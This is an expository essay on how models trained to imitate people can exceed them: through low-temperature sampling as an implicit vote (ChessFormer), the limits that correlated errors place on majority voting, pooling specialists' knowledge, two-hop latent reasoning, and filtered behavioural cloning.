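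The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Counting only the answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item, the experts scored 66.2%. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and a small model that they trained from scratch without the test items also beat the experts.

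Every false abstract is an edited text, so a model might still detect that it reads slightly unnaturally without predicting anything about the brain.

If the models do predict results, they seem to do it differently from experts. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for other models too (a correlation of 0.75), but there was little match with the items that were hard for experts (0.15). *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at this test. These findings fit Yudkowsky's guess about alien thinking better than Kulveit's about convergence, at least for this task.

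### Ability that the output doesn't show

A model that predicts mistakes well will repeat them. Suppose a pupil who keeps forgetting to carry the one writes "47 + 38 = 75" and "56 + 27 = 73". If the next line starts "29 + 45 =", a model that has picked up the pattern puts most of its probability on 64. A weaker model that has missed the pattern might answer 74, the correct sum, even though the pupil is more likely to write 64.

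Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone error-prone. She may have to understand the errors better than the person who makes them, and the audience sees only the errors. (Random slips are different. No model can tell where they will fall, and always taking the likeliest answer tends to remove them.)

The model may still be able to add correctly, and a different text, such as a page from an answer key, or training that rewards correct answers can bring that ability out. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the models' probabilities instead of asking for an opinion. Versions of the same models tuned for conversation did worse on the test than the base versions.

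A model's inferences about the writer also usually don't appear in the text it predicts. For example, a Reddit user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre used mainly in Melbourne. Knowing the city helps predict the rest of the thread, but an ordinary continuation would never mention it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess each user's age, income, location and five other attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of 1,066 labels.

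This isn't evidence of superhuman inference, because the researchers had made the correct labels themselves from the same profiles, so GPT-4 could at best match them, though at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and look things up online for the harder cases, while the models could do neither. However, the researchers could infer 51 of the labels only from the names of the forums, and GPT-4 got many of these from the comments alone, which hints that it could infer more from the text than they could.

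Asking a model a question directly doesn't always bring out what it can do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better in experiments. It was right 52% of the time. Random guessing would score 25%, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, GPT-4.1 reached 77% on pairs involving newer ideas. The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that GPT-4.1 already had much of what it needed to predict the results.

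Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The system got 29 right (64.4%), and the experts' votes got 22 right (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the experts' score to 27 (60.0%), two fewer than the system. The system had also trained on experimental outcomes, so it was not purely imitating people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task.

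### What bound remains

A perfect predictor that samples from its own predictions imitates the writers perfectly. On texts like those in the record, the performance ceiling therefore still holds, and the predictor's average score equals the writers' average.

A person who has only the text so far can do much worse at predicting what comes next than the people who wrote it. Suppose a list gives products of primes, each followed by its factors. The writers always get the factors right because they chose the primes before multiplying them. A model that matched them on numbers of any size would do something no human can, even though it would only be imitating the list. The limit for an imitator is set by what writers can produce with their instruments, their spare time and their knowledge of how things turned out.

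The ceiling also applies only to the kinds of text in the record. A researcher can give the model the methods of an experiment that nobody has run and have it write the results, so there is no demonstrator to compare it with. The model's accuracy then depends on how strongly the methods determine the result and how much of that relationship it learned in training. But it still predicts what a journal would print, so if a field regularly publishes a certain false finding, the best prediction is that false finding.

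## How averaging over many people removes individual errors

A model that perfectly predicts the people it imitates can outscore all of them if it favours the most likely options instead of choosing each option with its predicted probability.

The usual setting for this is the temperature, $T$. A network gives each option a score, and the program divides all the scores by $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. (*How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (2025) gives this standard definition for models that design molecules.) If the learned probabilities are $p_i$, the program picks option $i$ with probability

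$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Low-temperature sampling means drawing with a temperature $T$ well below 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the perfect copy of Ana, Ben and Carl plays its winning move 66% of the time instead of 50%. At 0.1 it plays that move 99.4% of the time, and near zero it plays only that move.

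Zhang and colleagues point out that this amounts to a vote. Because the copy averages its demonstrators, the probability it gives a move is the share of votes that move would get, on average, if each demonstrator played the position once. If the copy always plays its most likely move, it plays the one with the most expected votes. They also prove that if playing this way outscores the best demonstrator, so does sampling moves at any low enough temperature.

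### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose many players face a position with eleven plausible moves, only one of which is right. Each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten wrong moves at random, so each wrong move is chosen 6% of the time. A model trained to imitate the players learns these proportions. If it samples from them, it is right 40% of the time, like the players, but if it always plays the most likely move, it is right every time.

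That assumes the copy has learned the proportions exactly. If it has only 50 recorded moves from the position, a wrong move can appear as often as the right one by chance, but this happens less than 0.3% of the time. With 100 recorded moves, it happens less than once in a million.

Suppose the position now contains a tempting pawn capture that loses the queen. Players still find the right move 40% of the time, but they take the pawn 50% of the time and spread the other 10% over the nine remaining mistakes. Sampling from the mixture still gives the right move 40% of the time. The low-temperature copy is never right because the most likely move is now the blunder, and training on more recorded games only makes it more certain to take the pawn. The vote fails when more players choose one particular mistake than the right move, which here means that mistake makes up more than two-thirds of all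 errors.

Random slips disappear even with only one demonstrator. Ana finds the winning move 80% of the time, so a copy of Ana alone that always played her likeliest move would beat her. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a demonstrator who plays perfectly except for occasional random choices. (They prove a similar result for specialists who each guess outside their own field.)

Averaging removes a person's habitual error only if it includes other people who don't share it. Suppose one player attacks too early 55% of the time, another retreats needlessly 55% of the time, and both otherwise find the right move. Each player's most common move is wrong, but averaged over both players, the right move has 45% and each mistake has 27.5%, so a vote picks the right move. If both players had the same habit, the vote would pick the mistake every time instead of 55% of the time.

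### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested this using about a billion games that people played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind language models, each with 50 million adjustable numbers. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500, and called the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500.

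The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not give them the board position, the rules or the value of any move. To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

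At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000 in one place.) Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap. ChessFormer 1500 didn't significantly exceed its cap at any temperature.

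These ratings come from games against engines, which the researchers had rated using bots that imitate human players. The models never played the people in their data, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

The gain came from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 and, at each move, sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, which is by playing reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If they blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. The model still didn't play especially well, since it chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of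 the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data had too little diversity. Random errors may explain most of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. As evidence, they found that the entropy of the moves people chose in common positions fell as the rating cap rose.

This evidence is thin. It comes from three datasets and mostly leaves out the middle of the game, where nearly every position occurs only once. Better players also make fewer bad moves, which could lower the entropy whether or not they share their remaining errors. All three models were the same size and played without seeing the board, so a rating of about 1500 may have been the best such a model could reach, whatever games it learned from.

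### A test with independent errors

Abreu and colleagues call this route skill denoising, and tested it in a setting where they controlled the errors. They built a network of facts about invented people and places. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief about each fact it didn't know, such as the wrong country of birth for a person. Together the experts wrote ten million short paragraphs, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on them.

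With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 mostly disagree with one another, so the correct answer is the most common one.

The experiment shows that an ordinary language model can learn the proportions well enough for the vote to work. It doesn't test whether real people's errors are independent, because the researchers made the errors independent. Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote may not remove them. Real writers also read each other's work. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that social influence makes people's estimates converge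 without making them more accurate.

### Voting over a model's own answers

A language model usually answers a maths problem by writing out a solution that ends in a number. Lowering the temperature favours likely solutions, but the most likely solution may not end in the most likely number. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer, 18, through six solutions with a probability of 10% each, and a wrong answer, 26, through one solution with a probability of 25%. The most likely solution ends in 26, although the model has a 60% chance of reaching 18.

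ChessFormer can have the same problem because it writes a move one character at a time. If 40% of players favour a queen move and 20% favour each of three knight moves, the most likely first character is N, for knight, at 60%. Once the model picks N, it can no longer play the queen move, even though that is the most popular single move.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that prompts a model to reason step by step, samples many solutions at a temperature above zero, and returns the most common final answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by up to 17.9 percentage points. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) built the same idea into the sampling. Their method approximately sharpens the distribution of final answers, and it did better on maths and coding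 problems than sharpening the distribution of whole texts.

The voters here are samples from one model. As their number grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is right, accuracy on the question goes to 100%, and if it is wrong, accuracy goes to zero. (A program could instead choose among the samples with a score, which can rescue a right answer that few samples reach.)

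*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often each happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. On the worst question, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because the gains on a minority of questions were large. Both models were weak at this test, so their most common answer was often wrong.

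### How shared errors limit the vote

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for a majority vote among people to help with a two-way choice. Each person must be right more often than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions by majority vote. On nine questions out of ten, each member has an independent 70% chance of being right. On the tenth, a popular myth cuts this to 20%. One member alone is right 65% of the time. A very large panel gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every myth question wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time, and adding members can't raise its accuracy above that. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate with unlimited voters is the share of cases in which a common cause, such as the myth, pushes individual accuracy below one half.

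One can also express the limit through the correlation $\rho$ between two members' errors, which is about 0.1 for this panel. If each of $N$ members is right with probability $p$, the share of members who are right has a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr),$$

a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why adding voters stops helping. With independent errors the variance shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. With correlated ones it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. In this respect $N$ correlated voters are worth $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which is never more than $1/\rho$. For a thousand voters at a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten.

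Samples from a single model can be almost perfectly correlated. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), the language model Claude predicted how individual voters would vote, and gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the voters Claude represented worst. The problem is milder in people, but averaging one person's repeated estimates still helps less than averaging estimates from different people.

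Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The samples came from students' coursework, which did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with a known version showed similar overconfidence.

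Voting across a model's samples can remove only errors that vary from one sample to the next, and larger models don't necessarily make fewer of the errors that repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model gave in all 15 samples. As models grew, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of repeated ones stayed level or rose slightly.

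Combining answers from different models may remove errors that a single model keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one mid-sized model consistently made an error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option may be more plausible than the others, and counted single answers rather than errors that both models repeat every time.

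Shared errors can make voting much less effective. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weak models an equal vote probably also lowered the score. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that even with an unlimited number of voters, each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one voter, depending on which of the correlations measured between models from different families is used.

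When models reason at length before answering, their wrong answers match more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with their own reasoning mode switched on and off. In one case, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to a maths problem matched from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the spread of wrong answers mattered on fewer problems. On the main maths benchmark, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark tested reliably beat a plain vote.

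Most of these models were trained further after learning to imitate people, so the errors they share may not come from those people. Tan and colleagues mention later training and common misconceptions in the training data as possible causes, but didn't test either.

### What bound remains

Low-temperature sampling lets a model exceed the performance ceiling, but there is still a limit on how much likelier each choice can become (a density-ratio bound). With $K$ options, the likeliest has a probability of at least $1/K$, so it can become at most $K$ times likelier. In the example with eleven moves, the likeliest move started at 40%, so it becomes only 2.5 times likelier.

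A ratio of 2.5 at every move would multiply to about $10^{15}$ over the 38 or so moves of an average ChessFormer game. Voting over complete answers avoids this compounding. An answer has to appear at least once among the $n$ samples to win, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its original probability. So voting over 64 samples can't make any answer more than 64 times as likely, however long the working is.

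The support bound also holds, in a strong form. Where the copy is accurate, a program that always takes the most likely option does only what its demonstrators do most often in that situation. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert could not find. This seems right for single moves, though perhaps not for whole games.

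A model that always plays the most common human move discards rare good ideas along with rare mistakes. If only one chess player in a hundred sees a winning sacrifice, this model will never play it, whereas a model that chooses each move as often as people did will play it one time in a hundred.

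## How one model combines the knowledge of many specialists

A vote over everyone's answers fails when most people share the same mistake. Skill selection can avoid this, because the people who know a subject tend to write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues also describe skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that different people know into an answer none of them had.

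### When people write mostly about what they know

Suppose half the questions on a test are about law and half about cryptography. A lawyer gets 90% of the law questions right and 30% of the cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse, so each scores 60% overall. If each of them wrote 80% of the text on their own field, a perfect copy answers like the right specialist 80% of the time. It scores

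$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

The copy beats both people without any sharpening. The proof of the performance ceiling doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone contributes equally on every question. The 78% is still a human average, but it measures the accuracy of what the two people chose to write, and either would do worse if they had to answer every question.

Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition for two people, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the expected reward of $a$'s answer to question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the text on $x$ that $a$ wrote. Their Theorem 2.1 says that a copy can beat both people only if

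$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

In other words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. For the lawyer and the cryptographer:

| Share of each field's text written by its specialist | Value of the expression | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.36 | 78% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |

The proof starts from the copy's score on each question, which is $g_a r_a + g_b r_b$. Because the shares add up to one, the copy's average lead over $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b - r_a)]$, and its average lead over $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a - r_b)]$. If the copy beats both people, both leads are positive, so their sum, which is the expression in the theorem, is positive too.

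The sum can be positive even when one of the leads is negative. Suppose $a$ is right 90% of the time on every subject, $b$ is right 50% of the time, and $a$ writes 80% of the text. The copy then scores 82%, which is 32 points above $b$ but 8 points below $a$, so the sum is +0.24. The copy can beat $a$ only if $b$ answers some questions better than $a$ does and writes enough of the text about them.

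Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can pool the knowledge of specialists even if everyone writes equally about everything, provided it samples at a low temperature. In their Proposition 4, each question belongs to the field of one of $k$ specialists, who answer perfectly in their own field and at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 100 possible answers, the model gives the right answer a probability of 10.9%, of which 10 percentage points come from the specialist who knows it and 0.9 from the others' lucky guesses. It gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.9%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is therefore always right, and it beats every specialist on any test that covers at least two fields.

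The result depends on outsiders guessing at random. If two of the nine outsiders believe the same myth, the myth gets more than 20% and becomes the most likely answer. Selection can overcome a shared myth only if the specialists write enough. If 99 laypeople share a myth about contracts and one lawyer knows the right answer, the lawyer has to write more than 99 times as much about contracts as the average layperson before the right answer becomes the most likely.

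A trained model may not learn equally from all its sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. The training data also included consequences that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones. A minority of reliable sources might therefore influence a model more than their share of the text would suggest.

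### Tests of selection

Abreu and colleagues tested selection with their network of about 54,500 facts about invented people and places, which they split into 5,000 clusters of about eleven related facts. Each simulated expert knew some clusters better than others, and knew 1% of all the facts in one version of the test and 10% in another.

A parameter $\alpha$ set how strictly experts kept to their fields. An expert who was right about a fraction $s$ of the facts in a cluster wrote down each of them with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they wrote down 20% of the facts that came up from such clusters and were nearly always wrong.

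The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs written by these experts. With enough experts, its accuracy was close to perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Its accuracy also rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1.

The experiment doesn't separate selection from voting as cleanly as its design suggests. The experts' false beliefs were random substitutions rather than shared myths, so taking the most likely answer could remove many of them anyway. If 1% of the experts know a cluster fully and the rest know nothing about it, only about 5% of the statements about that cluster are true at $\alpha = 0.8$. The true answer can still be the most likely one, but only because the false statements are spread across many different answers.

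In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) built a chess model that selects among specialists inside it. They took a small model that had learned from ordinary players' games, made ten copies, and trained each on the moves of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen. Then they merged the five strongest copies into one network. A trained component called a router chooses two of the five to rely on and can change its choice during the game.

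The original model scored 54% against the weakest level of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. The best single-grandmaster model scored 66%, and the merged model scored 69%. Merged models built from parts trained on random portions of the same games did worse, so the differences between the players seem to have helped. But all these models were far weaker than the grandmasters they copied, and they lost many games by making illegal moves, which counted as forfeits. Blocking illegal moves raised the best single-grandmaster model's score from 66% to 76%, a bigger gain than the three points from merging.

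### Joining facts that different people know

Suppose a chemist reports that a compound thins the blood, and a physician reports that patients with a certain disease have unusually thick blood. Someone who read both reports could suggest trying the compound against the disease. If nobody has written that suggestion down, selecting from what people have written can't produce it.

The simplest test of whether a model can combine facts is a two-hop question, which chains two facts together. To name the award that a film's screenwriter won, the model has to find the screenwriter first and then the award. Researchers call the screenwriter, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

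In this part of their study, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a single cluster and no false beliefs. They trained a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 two-hop facts to show the format, each combining two facts from the same expert's field. Each test question required one fact from each of two experts.

The model knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Always guessing the most common answer for the second relation would have scored 20%. Describing the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and letting it name the bridge entity before answering raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the bridge turns the task back into selection, because some expert could answer each step.

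They also give a reason to expect a model to learn to combine facts. It could memorise every two-hop answer separately, or it could store each single fact once and learn a procedure for combining them. The second solution is simpler once the number of two-hop examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the complexity of the procedure. The experiment had 80,000 such examples and about 54,500 facts, so a learner that always found the simplest solution should have learned to combine facts, unless that fixed amount was very large. The model in the experiment still got two-thirds of the new questions wrong.

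### Why a model can know two facts and fail to join them

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a sharper failure in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught GPT-4o and three other models facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two facts came in separate training examples. The models could recall each fact, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although their training had included worked answers for 450 other couples.

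The models did answer some questions without writing out their reasoning when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. This does little to help combine specialists' knowledge, because someone has already put the two facts together.

Models also had some success connecting two facts when one came from pretraining. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who had created each person's favourite. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered correctly about 20% of the time. It knew the fact from pretraining about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both facts.

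To answer the question about Russ at once, a model has to find Hay in its earlier layers and then use Hay to look up the city in the later ones. If facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the wrong order for only about half the questions. Forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second didn't help. Training on Russ's marriage teaches the model to produce the word "Hay" as an output, and Balesni and colleagues suspect that this representation doesn't work as the input to another lookup.

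*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) supports this explanation. Shi trained three models on facts that contradicted what they had already learned, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked questions such as who the head of state of that person's country is. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Shi then replaced a model's internal state at the description of the country with the original model's state when processing the country's name. In a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised one model's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how it had learned the facts, to about 55%. So the model could use the second fact, the country's head of state, more often when the country was represented as it was in the original model.

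Shi also changed the training to push the internal state towards that form, and accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%. The original models scored 51% to 54% on the same kinds of question using facts from pretraining.

A model may also need practice using a particular fact as the second step in a chain of reasoning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step in some training example, but accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own. The first fact needed no such practice. If large models learn the same way, they will connect a specialist's fact to other fields more easily when people in that specialty already reason from it.

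The same researchers got their network to answer all kinds of two-hop question by running the same layers twice, so that both lookups used the same weights. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports success from adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. These settings were synthetic, and the gains may not carry over to ordinary language-model training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed networks that pass the bridge entity to a second run through the layers. Two of their three designs answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the networks still recalled both facts.

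Real-world questions can make models look better at joining facts than they are. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because her name and that country often appear together. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Shi's figure of 51% to 54% for facts from pretraining may be partly due to such shortcuts.

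Still, the failures of small models don't establish a fixed limit. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that frontier models have become much better at following chains without writing out their reasoning, and that Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on chains of five and six hops.

Models have also combined knowledge in a different way, by inferring one hidden fact from many clues. For example, if separate documents each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different known city, only the full set identifies the unnamed city. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that only hinted at a piece of information. The models could then state that information without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

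Writing out the steps avoids the problem of passing the bridge between layers, but mistakes accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability $p$, a chain of $k$ steps is right with probability $(1-p)^k$. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) uses this formula to explain its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the paper's neuroscience questions fell from 86.9% on three-hop questions to 82.2% on five-hop questions. With an error rate of 4% per step, a chain of twenty unchecked steps would be right only 44% of the time.

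The questions in all the two-hop tests also specify which facts to connect. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse tells the model to identify the spouse and then find where that person was born. Nobody has asked a question that connects the chemist's compound to the physician's disease, so the model would have to find that pair itself among the about 500 billion pairs that a million facts can form. It may never do so, even if it answers every two-hop question correctly.

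### Breadth and depth

Breadth alone can put a model far ahead of any one person on an exam that covers many fields. Suppose a model scores 70% in each of ten fields, while each specialist scores 90% in their own field and 30% in the other nine. Each specialist averages 36% over the whole exam, about half the model's score, but outscores the model in their own field. To show that a model has more than breadth, researchers have to compare it with specialists in the specialists' own fields.

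In the neuroscience test by Luo and colleagues, the models beat the experts. The test is also fairly good evidence that their success came from imitation, because tuning the models for conversation lowered their scores. But it covers only one field and one kind of judgement, so it can't show that models would also beat experts in law or cryptography.

A generalist model can also do worse than a specialized one. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, a much smaller model trained specifically on neuroscience beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 percentage points on three-hop reasoning and 5.8 on five-hop reasoning. Gemini had no such training and, according to the paper, would probably improve with it.

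Current chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their scores across many subjects don't isolate what imitation contributed. Reinforcement learning may itself teach a model to combine skills. Claims that a model has linked two distant literatures are even harder to interpret, because someone may have already published the link, perhaps in an obscure thesis in the training data, or the user may have hinted at it in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude this problem from two-hop questions, but a scientific idea can be worded in many more ways than the name of a country.

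### How far pooled knowledge can go

If a model only selects, and samples from the probabilities it learned, its score on each question is an average over people. It therefore can't do better than a panel that sends every question to whoever is best at it:

$$R(\hat f) \le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_i r_i(x)\Big].$$

The lawyer and the cryptographer would score 90% as such a panel. Each scored 60% alone, and the model trained to imitate them scored 78%, so the panel's limit is well above the best individual's score. Low-temperature sampling can raise the model's score further by removing the specialists' own slips.

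The copy that scored 78% is the base policy itself, so limiting a model's distance from the base policy, however tightly, does not stop it from outperforming people this way.

A model that joins facts may answer questions that nobody on the panel can. In the invented world of Abreu and colleagues, about 54,500 facts yielded some 65,000 two-hop answers that no expert could have given, and longer chains would add more. Each answer still depends on facts that some expert supplied. If the chemist was wrong about the compound, the suggestion for treating the disease is unfounded, and even if both reports are right, someone has to run a trial to find out whether the treatment works.

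## Imitating only the best demonstrations

A model that combines the knowledge of many specialists depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Engineers can also select good demonstrations themselves if they can tell which ones went well. The mildest method is to delete the bad ones. The most drastic is to infer the demonstrators' goal from a ranking of their demonstrations, then train a system to pursue that goal without copying anyone.

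### Keeping the top fraction

Filtered behavioural cloning needs a dataset in which every trajectory has a score. The engineer sorts the trajectories by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and trains on those with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The top tenth average about 67.5, so a perfect copy of them also averages about 67.5, instead of 50. Keeping only the top ten demonstrations raises this to about 76, and keeping only the best one raises it to about 82. No choice of $q$ can raise the copy's average above that best score, because it is the average of the demonstrations kept.

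Whether a system that scores 67.5 exceeds its demonstrators depends on who they were. If one person gave all 1,000 demonstrations, the system beats that person's average by 17.5 points because it imitates only their best attempts. If 1,000 people gave one demonstration each, and each person would always get the same score, the system scores well below the best of them, who scores 82.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested filtering on recordings of simulated robots and Atari video games. The demonstrators were computer programs. A score of 100 matches an expert program on the robot tasks and a professional player on the games.

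| Recorded behaviour | All data | Best 40% | Best 25% | Best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, one fixed program (mean of four tasks) | 61 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Robots, a program while it was learning (mean of four tasks) | 19 | 38 | 46 | 54 |
| Breakout | 139 | 108 | 74 | 29 |
| Pong | 85 | 73 | 13 | 3 |

Filtering barely improved the score in the first row, where a single program had produced all the data and the quality varied little. It nearly tripled the score in the second row, where the data ranged from the program's clumsy first attempts to its later competent ones.

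Filtering hurt performance on the Atari games. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, since they used only 1% of the available recordings. The number of recorded steps can't be the whole reason, because the learning robots' records contained even fewer. A policy that learns from screen images probably needs more examples than one that receives a few numbers about a robot's joints.

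Filtering can even extract a good policy from random behaviour. In a game called Key-to-Door, a player must pick up a key in one room, cross a second room, and reach a door in a third. Random moves succeed 3.1% of the time. A system trained to copy 10,000 random games succeeded 1.6% of the time, and one trained to copy only the successful games among them succeeded 95.1% of the time.

### What filtering throws away

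Keeping only the best human demonstrations can lower performance, as it did in the Atari games. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. Six operators of varying skill supplied 300 demonstrations. A policy cloned from all 300 succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 66% for one cloned from only the 100 demonstrations by the two best operators.

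The variety of demonstrations matters as well as their number. Keeping only the best drivers' trips can make a system trained to imitate drivers more likely to drift off the road, because those drivers may never leave the middle of the lane, and only the worse drivers' trips show how to steer back from the edge.

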